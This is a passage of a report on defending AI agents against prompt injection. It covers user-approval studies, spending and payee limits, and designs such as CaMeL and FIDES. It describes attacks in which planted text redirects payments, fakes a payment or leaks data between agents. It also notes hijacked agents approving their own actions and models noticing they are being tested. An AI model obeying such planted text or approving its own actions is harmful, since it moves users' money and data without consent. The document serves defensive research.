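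Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, a true failure rate of up to about 2.3% would be consistent with a score of zero failures. But Anthropic chose the scenarios, and real attackers will look for attacks that aren't in the set.

A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's two newest models, were the most likely of its recent models to remark that they might be in a test. The company says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The finding concerns the models' evaluations in general, but it is a reason to be cautious about any rate measured in a laboratory.

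The other companies publish less that outsiders can compare. In April 2026, OpenAI reported a robustness score for GPT-5.5 against known attacks on connected apps, and VentureBeat notes that the score covers only that route. Google continually attacks its Chrome agent with automatically generated websites and uses the attacks' success rate to judge each change to the product, but Parker's account of this testing doesn't include the rate.

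## How well user approval works

When an agent asks for approval, its user becomes the last check before a payment or message goes out. With a lower approval limit, Marta would have had to spot the thief's account number herself. User studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that people often approve a wrong action even when it is shown on their screen.

### What approval rates show

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's programming agent approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. These rates alone don't show whether users are paying attention. If one request in 50 is harmful, a user who judges every request correctly will approve 98% of them, while a user who approves everything without reading it will approve 100%.

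To test user approval, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, so the right answer was to refuse. The command never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the prompt appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

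The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a wrong click had no consequences for them. Anthropic also published the results to justify making the automated check the default.

An independent study found no such advantage for automated review. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who decided on each action individually let through 96 of 238 such actions (40%). When a model reviewed the actions instead, about 46% went through. The actions in Yan's study were less clear-cut than Anthropic's dangerous command, and some participants may not have minded them.

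### Whether people notice

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people tasks such as choosing a job candidate with help from an agent the researchers had compromised, then asked whether anything had seemed unusual. Of those who saw one warning at the start, 8.6% said yes or were unsure. The share was 20.0% with a reminder beside every answer and 25.0% with a pop-up that interrupted work when the agent's output was suspicious. The paper gives two different sets of group sizes for these conditions, so the exact gains are uncertain.

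Participants rated the medical task as the most dangerous, but they noticed only 7.3% of the attacks in it. Technical experts did slightly worse than other people, although the gap is small enough to be due to chance.

People can also be confident that an agent's work is correct when it isn't. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues had 36 people write short programs with a coding agent. In 71 tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the visible checks didn't catch, and participants fixed only 28 of them. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

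A visible failure made participants more careful, but apparently not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that immediately followed a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These samples are small, and the defects were programming errors rather than attacks.

### Habituation

People pay less attention to a request they have seen many times, an effect called habituation. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracked 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and they wrote 22% fewer detailed comments. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects over the same period, so a general relaxation of standards doesn't explain the change. The study doesn't show how much bad code the reviewers let through.

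Some users turn approval prompts off. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files. It linked 80 of them to automatic approval and 31 to prompts that showed a command but not its effect.

Users who skip approval prompts may still be supervising the agent. Experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically more often, but they also interrupt the agent more often, according to usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that software shouldn't treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may only reflect fatigue.

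### What approval needs

For approval to work, the user has to see the true action, understand it and have time to think about it. Requests also have to be rare enough that the user keeps paying attention. Each condition can fail in different ways:

| Condition | Voice assistant | Long task | Unattended run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing the true action | The user hears a short summary once | The request shows only the latest step | Nobody is looking |
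| Understanding it | Similar names sound alike, and account numbers are hard to check by ear | The effect depends on earlier steps | The user's advance rules may not fit the case |
| Having time | The user may be driving or cooking | The user returns late and wants the result | The deadline may pass overnight |
| Few requests | Saying "yes" becomes a reflex | One session can produce dozens | Users are tempted to allow everything in advance |

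Text from strangers can also reach voice assistants. OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerability Exploited via Malicious Notifications on Android* describes attacks that reached Gemini through notifications.

Long tasks make it harder to see what a request means. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent asks to send the auditor a report, which sounds fine, but the file contains the full invoice data. They tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions. Each row of the table adds something to the one above it:

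| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

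More information clearly helped, but only 20 users saw each screen, so the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Half the requests were harmful, far more than in normal use, which probably made people more suspicious.

A better display doesn't always lead to better decisions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on checking an agent that uses a computer. In one, a participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items added to a food order, although the cart contained only two. A redesigned display helped people find errors faster, but it didn't make them meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error.

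Checking during a task may work better than checking at the end. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) tested both with 48 participants, who had to repair the agent's mistakes. Participants finished 13.54% sooner with checks along the way, and 81% preferred them. An attacker's instruction may be harder to spot than the ordinary mistakes in this study.

Unattended runs can't rely on user approval because nobody is there to give it. According to Anthropic, Claude Code ends such a run after repeated blocks instead of turning to the user. This is safer than continuing, but the work doesn't get done, which is also a problem with supervised execution in companies.

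Researchers have obtained valid approvals from users who did not know what they were approving.

### Fifty requests a day

Suppose an agent sends its user 50 requests a day, one of which is harmful. The user reads some carefully and approves the rest on sight. Suppose also that careful reading takes 33 seconds and catches 76% of harmful requests, as in the last row of Hossain and colleagues' results, while approving on sight takes two seconds and catches none.

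**chance of catching the harmful request = share of requests read × 76%**

| Share read carefully | Time per day | Chance of catching the harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 28 minutes | 76% |
| 50% | 15 minutes | 38% |
| 20% | 7 minutes | 15% |
| 5% | 3 minutes | 4% |

By this model, the 17% refusal rate early in Anthropic's test means users read slightly more than one request in five, and the later 5% rate means they read about one in 15. A user who reads every request spends almost half an hour a day on it, and would also refuse about seven of the 49 legitimate requests if they refused them as often as the volunteers did.

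If the software sent only the five riskiest requests, the user could read them all in under three minutes and would still have a 76% chance of catching the harmful one, as long as it was among the five. If it was among the five only half the time, the chance would fall to 38%. Reading half of all 50 requests would give the same chance but take about five times as long. Vendors' lists of actions that need approval follow this reasoning, but the wrong rule can filter out the one request the user needs to see, as Marta's €500 payment limit did.

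The example also assumes that people read more carefully when they get fewer approval requests, and Yan's study gives some reason to doubt this. One group set a rule in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. This reduced the average number of approval requests from 18 to about 11, but 60% of the actions beyond what the user had asked for went through, compared with 40% for people who were asked about every action. The group had chosen "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, and usually said yes when asked.

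### The case for and against approval

Approval can stop careless attacks. Someone who asked for a recipe and sees a request to pay $5,000 will probably refuse. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 22 people completed 16 tasks on websites with manipulative designs, such as boxes ticked in advance. When participants supervised an agent, they were less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of the tasks. They almost always examined the agent's action when it explicitly asked them to, for example before placing an order. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so people refuse more often when the question seems worth answering.

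Approval also creates a record of who agreed to an action and when, which helps investigators and makes clear who was responsible for the decision.

The main argument against approval is that people get used to approving requests, so they check less carefully just when an agent is busiest. Supervising an agent can also narrow what people look at. Several of Tang's participants considered only the product the agent had chosen and never saw the alternatives.

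Approval can also shift the blame to users without giving them a real chance to prevent the harm. Tang and colleagues warn that, without clear rules, responsibility falls on the users "least able to manage the risk". A recorded click doesn't prove that the user understood the request, and the attacks on AP2's sample shop produced valid signatures for purchases that nobody had approved. Approval is therefore weak grounds for making Marta bear a loss. The record would be fairer if it included exactly what the screen showed her.

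### Alternatives at the same moment

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found large gaps in usability, transparency and user control. Designers can handle the moment before an action in several other ways, but the user studies above mostly tested prompts and warnings, so the comparison here is based largely on reasoning.

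**Confirmation on a separate device** sends the request to a phone that the agent can't control. A hijacked agent then can't approve its own action, as some agents did in the Circle wallet tests, or change what the user sees. But the user can still approve a request without reading it, and someone who gets 50 a day on a phone will probably tire of them just as quickly.

**A plain statement from ordinary software** tells the user the payee and amount, taken from the actual payment, not the agent's description. For Marta it might read: "Pay €480 to a new account. You have never paid this account before." The second sentence matters most, because the supplier's name and the amount looked normal. Hossain's results support showing exact details and consequences, but the researchers warn that an incorrect statement could also mislead users. The software must ask again if any detail changes after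 approval. Even an accurate statement wouldn't have told Marta that the sander lacked a connector.

**Delayed execution** holds an action for a set time so that the user can cancel it. Marta could review a day's payments in one list instead of answering each request as it came in, and the agent could keep working while she slept. She would still have to check the list, and the notice would have to reach her through a channel where the agent couldn't delete it. A one-day delay is fine for most invoices but too long for an urgent payment.

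**An undo period** lets the action take effect but keeps it reversible for a while. It works well for deleted files, calendar entries and changed settings, because the user only has to act if the agent was wrong. It doesn't help once someone has read an email or a cryptocurrency transfer has been confirmed, or if the user notices the mistake after the period ends.

Marta could combine several of these measures for first payments to a new account. Her bank's app could show the payee, the amount and the warning on her phone, then hold the money for a day. She might still approve the payment, because suppliers do change banks, but she would have time to call the supplier to check.

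## Limits enforced outside the model

If Marta's bank holds every first payment to a new account for a day, the hold applies regardless of what her assistant has read or what she has approved. Ordinary software applies the rule to the payment itself, so no wording in an email can change the result. People who design such limits assume that the model will sometimes obey planted text, so they restrict what can happen next. The limits fail when the rule allows the harmful action or when the agent can change the rule.

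### Permissions that are narrow and expire

A permission check runs in the software that receives a tool call. It compares the call with a grant, which states which tools the agent may use, how much it may spend and how long the grant lasts. If a request for a mail summary gave Marta's assistant permission only to read mail, the payment software would reject the thief's €480 order.

*Provable Authority* (2026), a proposed protocol for delegating authority, gives the example of a company's payment agent that holds a short-lived key instead of unrestricted access to the bank account. The agent can pay a $3,800 invoice from an established vendor without human approval. A $50,000 payment to a new vendor needs verified payee details and two people's approval of that exact payment. Their approval doesn't raise the agent's own limit for later payments.

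An expiry date on an agent's permission to pay limits repeated theft. If planted text led the agent to schedule a weekly €480 payment from Marta's account, and its permission expired the same day, she would lose only the first payment.

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) creates a separate permission grant for each task. A request to pay BillPay $100 produces a grant for one $100 payment to BillPay. The software rejects the same payment to anyone else, and it rejects a repeat because the first payment has used up the grant. If the agent needs a step that the original request didn't cover, a separate model reviews it and may add a grant. This makes the system more flexible, but a mistake by that model could let an attack through.

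A permission check can only enforce what the owner wrote. *APort Vault* (2026) tests payment agents under five policies. The loosest allows payments of up to $50,000 to anyone, and the strictest allows none. Under the loosest policy, the test counts every transfer as correct because the owner allowed it.

### Lists of allowed payees

A payee list restricts who can receive money. The check usually runs in the wallet or in software between the agent and the payment tool. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) compiled a written policy into such a check, which let the agent pay only people named by the user or already in the account's transaction history.

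They tested it on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark in which agents do simulated office, travel, Slack and banking work while planted text tries to redirect them. The attack success rate fell from 46.5% to zero. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 79.2% to 70.8%, but there were only 16 banking tasks, so the true drop could be much larger or close to zero.

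The list still let some wrong payments through. In 8 of 288 attacked cases, the agent redirected the planted payment to someone already in the account's history. The check also blocked payment of a genuine bill because the account number appeared only in the bill. In Marta's case, it would have blocked payment to the thief's new account, but if her supplier changed banks, it would also block payments to the supplier's new account until she added it herself.

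Wallet companies already offer similar controls. Circle lets owners allow or block particular recipients and confirms each rule with a code sent by email. The code protects the list only if the agent can't read the mailbox, and the agent's access to the mailbox was the weakness in the Circle wallet tests. Coinbase says agents using its payment tools can't change spending limits or send money to arbitrary addresses. They can pay only services that use x402, a protocol for charging software automatically. A dishonest seller could still run such a service.

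A payee list also doesn't stop a real shop from selling Marta the wrong sander. If planted text can change the supplier's entry in her address book, a check that relies on the address book will approve payments to the thief.

### Caps on spending and order size

A spending cap limits the amount of each payment, and sometimes the total over a day or a session. According to Coinbase's *Introducing Agentic Wallets*, its wallets have caps on each session and each transaction, and never expose their private keys to the model. *Hardening x402* (2026) puts per-payment and daily limits in the client software that pays for online services. If a server requests more than the owner allowed, the software blocks the payment even if the agent has agreed to it.

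An order-size cap does the same for a trading agent. The fake good news in Wang and Saxena's simulation produced orders of about $16,000, so a cap of $2,000 would have cut each order to an eighth of its size. But an agent that keeps believing similar reports could still reach $16,000 in eight days, so the owner also needs a cap on the total holding.

A limit can also apply to the number of payments. *ActWithin* (2026) studies a shared limit on how many payments in a batch may be replaced and compares it with a single spending cap on the replacements. A limit on the number could stop a thief who diverts many small invoice payments that together stay below the spending cap.

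### Five dollars from 10,000 agents

Caps are much weaker when a thief takes a little from many people. Suppose 10,000 agents read a planted order for $5, all of them obey and each has a cap of $50:

**expected loss = 10,000 agents × 100% obeying × 100% passing the gate × $5 = $50,000**

No agent comes near its $50 cap, which only limits the loss from one round of the attack on 10,000 agents to $500,000. Lowering the cap to $4 would stop this order, but the thief could ask for $3, the price of the fake licence that Zscaler found.

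Limits on the payee work better here. If every owner allowed only known payees, every payment to a new thief would be blocked. That is too strict for an agent that has to buy from unfamiliar sellers, so a payment company could instead cap the total a new payee can receive from all its customers. If it froze everything above $500 until someone had reviewed the account, the thief would get 100 payments of $5 and the other 9,900 would be held.

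The thief could bring the total back to $50,000 by opening 100 payee accounts. He could also spread the theft across companies that don't share information. With 20 payment companies and 500 victims at each, each company would see only $2,500 of payments and release $500, for a total loss of $10,000. A limit across accounts therefore works best at a bank or network that handles a large share of the payments and makes new accounts hard to open.

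Payee reputation systems are meant to make new identities less useful. A thief can easily create fake buyers to praise his shop, so *Anduin* (2026), a proposed reputation system for marketplaces where agents buy, ties ratings to real spending. If the fake buyers have spent a total of *m* with sellers that a given buyer already trusts, they can raise the shop's rating for that buyer by at most *m*, however many of them there are.

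The proof assumes that none of the buyer's trusted sellers is working with the thief. A thief who expects to collect $50,000 might spend several thousand on a good rating, and a seller without a rating might be honest and new.

### Checks that ignore the agent's account of events

A back-end check runs in the service that carries out the action, such as a bank or booking system. The service looks up the relevant facts itself instead of accepting the agent's statement that an earlier step succeeded.

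*From Recon to Free Flights* (Amit, 2026), by a researcher at the security company Akamai, describes a fictional AI travel agent whose rules forbid issuing a ticket before payment. An attacker convinces the model that a payment has taken place. The booking service then accepts a made-up transaction number, because its designers assumed the agent had checked it. Amit recommends that the booking service look up the number in the payments database, check that the amount matches the ticket, and confirm that the payment hasn't been used before.

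This is the same kind of fix as comparing two email addresses before sending an Instagram reset link. It stops false claims about facts the service can look up, but it doesn't help if the payment is real and the customer wanted a different flight.

### Separating reading from acting

An agent that reads strangers' text and has a payment tool can go from reading a planted instruction to making a payment in a single step. In 2023 Willison proposed splitting the work between a privileged model, which sees the user's request and chooses the tools, and a quarantined model, which reads the outside text and has no tools. Planted text can then at most corrupt the quarantined model's answer. Under this split, each model stays within Meta's Agents Rule of Two.

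The division protects the choice of actions but not the information used in them. If the quarantined model reads an account number from an email, a thief can still change the number. CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, adds a record of where each value came from. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its parts, and a payment shows how they work together. Suppose Marta asks her assistant to pay this month's timber invoice:

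1. The privileged model sees only her request and the list of tools. It writes a short program that finds the supplier's latest email, extracts the amount and account number, and makes the payment.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the email. It marks the text as untrusted, and the privileged model never sees it.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an amount and an account number. The interpreter marks both as untrusted because they came from untrusted text.
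4. The program reaches the payment step. Before the money moves, a policy written in ordinary code checks the call and the origin of each value.
5. Under a rule that Nikolaou and colleagues give as an example, the payment may go ahead only if neither the recipient nor the amount comes from untrusted data. The policy refuses.

If Marta had asked only for a summary, the program would have contained no payment step. The thief's instruction could not have added one, and at worst would have spoiled the summary.

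The rule in the fifth step would also refuse an honest invoice. A more practical version could take the account number from a list of suppliers that Marta maintains herself, and accept the amount from the email if it is below a cap. The thief could then make her overpay her real supplier, but he couldn't collect the money.

Nikolaou and colleagues extend CaMeL to run some of the checks on the whole program before any tool runs, so a plan that would break a rule at its last step fails before the agent has done anything. The system then gives the privileged model the path that broke the rule and prompts it to repair the plan.

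### How FIDES labels information

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system from Microsoft researchers. Its planning model chooses one step at a time, as an ordinary agent does, so it doesn't need a complete program at the start. The software controls what the model sees.

Each piece of data carries two labels, one for whether it is trusted and one for who may read it. A value made from several others combines their restrictions, so a summary of one trusted and one untrusted email is untrusted, and only people allowed to read both emails may receive it.

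When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it and gives the planning model only a name for it. The model can pass that name to another tool without reading the text. It can also retrieve the text itself, but FIDES then treats the whole conversation as untrusted and blocks consequential actions, such as payments. This resembles the rule on dropping privileges that David C cites.

Some tasks need one small fact from the hidden text, such as whether an email requests a meeting. An isolated model can read the email and return only "yes" or "no". The planning model can use this answer because a word from a fixed list can't carry an instruction. A policy may therefore allow the agent to create a calendar event, even though the sender has influenced that decision.

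### Security and usefulness on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues attacked agents running on GPT-4o. After they removed cases they thought the benchmark had scored wrongly, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off. With the checks on, none succeeded against either agent. The policy checks therefore provided the security, and hiding text from the model mainly let the agent complete more tasks with the checks on.

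The zero result depends on correct labels. The researchers marked as untrusted every data field that any of the benchmark's attacks used, so they knew where the planted text would appear. A company labelling its own data wouldn't know this.

The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
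| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES did worse on banking tasks because in 43.8% of them the right actions depend on what the agent reads. Many ask the agent to open a file and do what it says, such as pay a bill, and FIDES blocks these by design. A stronger model helped in other cases. FIDES beat the ordinary agent with checks by an average of 16 points with OpenAI's o1 and 8 points with GPT-4o.

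CaMeL's cost also depends heavily on the model. Yu and colleagues report that in its original evaluation it completed 77% of tasks in the main configuration, compared with 84% without it, and that the loss ranged from 3 to 32 points across six configurations. Later tests by researchers with competing designs found larger losses:

| Test | Attack success without CaMeL | With CaMeL | Tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
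|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, Qwen3-max | 21.2% | 0.0% | 66.3% | 43.1% |
| Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, 15 open-weight models | 16.7% | 0.1% | 59.4% | 24.9% |

Thirteen of the 15 models in the second test were small, and small models often can't write a working program. On one of them, 68% of CaMeL's attempts produced no runnable program. CaMeL also used more than three times as much text per task as an unprotected agent, and in ToolFence's timing test it took almost 13 times as long.

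### Successors and deployments

Xu and colleagues also tested three designs in which the agent's own model writes the rules that code then enforces. The rules let attacks through on 14 of the 15 models under Progent, which uses a list of permissions, 13 under IPIGuard, which uses a map of planned tool calls, and 11 under DRIFT, which uses a plan and a checklist. The code enforced the rules correctly, but the model had written bad ones.

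In CapLite, code derives the rules from the tools' descriptions. The model must commit to every action that changes something before it reads any outside text. The software then allows an action only if its recipient, amount and target match values in the user's request. None of 13,935 attack attempts succeeded, and CapLite used less text than an unprotected agent. But it completed only 28.1% of tasks when there was no attack, less than half the unprotected agent's share. Planted text can still affect dates, the wording of messages and the agent's final answer.

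If a recipient appears only in an email, CapLite asks the user to confirm it. Marta would again face approval requests, but only when her own words had not specified the recipient.

ToolFence, which uses single-use grants, reduced usefulness much less on AgentDojo. With it, no attack succeeded and Qwen3-max completed 64.3% of tasks, compared with 66.3% without protection. On a benchmark of attacks that unfold over many steps, 29.4% still succeeded.

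Protecting each agent separately doesn't protect a group of them. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, planted an instruction in a database of job applicants and asked a team of three CaMeL agents to send a colleague a summary on Slack. The coordinating agent pasted the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as its user's words and added a step to its program that emailed the data to an outsider. Costello's two tickets exploited a similar weakness.

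Multi-CaMeL, a version of CaMeL for groups of agents, sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. The attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The demonstrated attack is a better reason to use separate channels than the small difference between the last two average rates.

*INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL and Progent to control an agent's use of a command line and tested them on five models. Neither adaptation clearly reduced attack success, and Progent cut the share of tasks completed by 64 to 75% on three of the four models measured. The paper limits this finding to its own adaptations. A command line may be a hard case because one permitted command can start many other programs, as git could in Google's repository.

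Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that the company's Agent Framework included FIDES as an experimental feature. FIDES checks labels before each tool runs, and developers can set it to turn blocked calls into approval requests. By default, it hides untrusted text from the main model.

According to the announcement, the software treats a tool's results as trusted if the developer forgets to label the tool. Once untrusted text enters the main model's conversation, the rest of the run counts as untrusted unless the developer removes that text, so a long task could produce many blocked calls and approval requests. Microsoft's *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* also describes prototypes based on GitHub's Copilot command-line tool.

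### When the text has to inform the choice

These designs work best when the user's request settles the action and its important details, but many requests don't. *AutoDojo* (2026) classified the 60 tasks in a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, and found that the user left the action itself open in 12 and some detail of it open in 30. It also reports that AgentDyn's tests of CaMeL found no successful attacks and no completed tasks on any model tried. *AgentDyn* (2026) attributes the low attack success of several other defences partly to the same kind of overblocking.

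The account number on a bill is the simplest example of an open detail. ToolFence can require that number to come from the bill the user named, so an instruction planted in any other document can't change it. But Marta's thief wrote from her supplier's real mailbox, so he could have put his account number in the bill itself. The known-payee check by Yu and colleagues would block that payment, but it would also block payments to an honest supplier with a new account.

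A trading agent has to let the news affect what it does. Its plan might be to read the day's reports and sell a company's shares if the company is in serious trouble. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that under CaMeL, untrusted data can still determine which planned branch the program takes, so a false report of an arrest would make the agent sell. Reducing the report to "yes" or "no" doesn't help, because one false "yes" is enough to trigger the sale. CaMeL does prevent the report from making the agent act outside the plan, such as by sending the investor's cash to a stranger. Order-size caps and checks on where the news came from have to provide the remaining protection.

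A shopping agent has the same difficulty with product descriptions. If the quarantined model reads the catalogue and picks the seller's sander, its choice is untrusted. A strict rule would then block every purchase the agent selects from a catalogue, while a lenient rule would let the agent buy the sander. Marta could narrow the choice by having ordinary code reject any product whose listing doesn't state that it connects to a dust extractor. The seller fills in the listing, so he could still lie, but he would have to make a specific false claim about the product. If the shop kept a copy, Marta could use it to get a refund.
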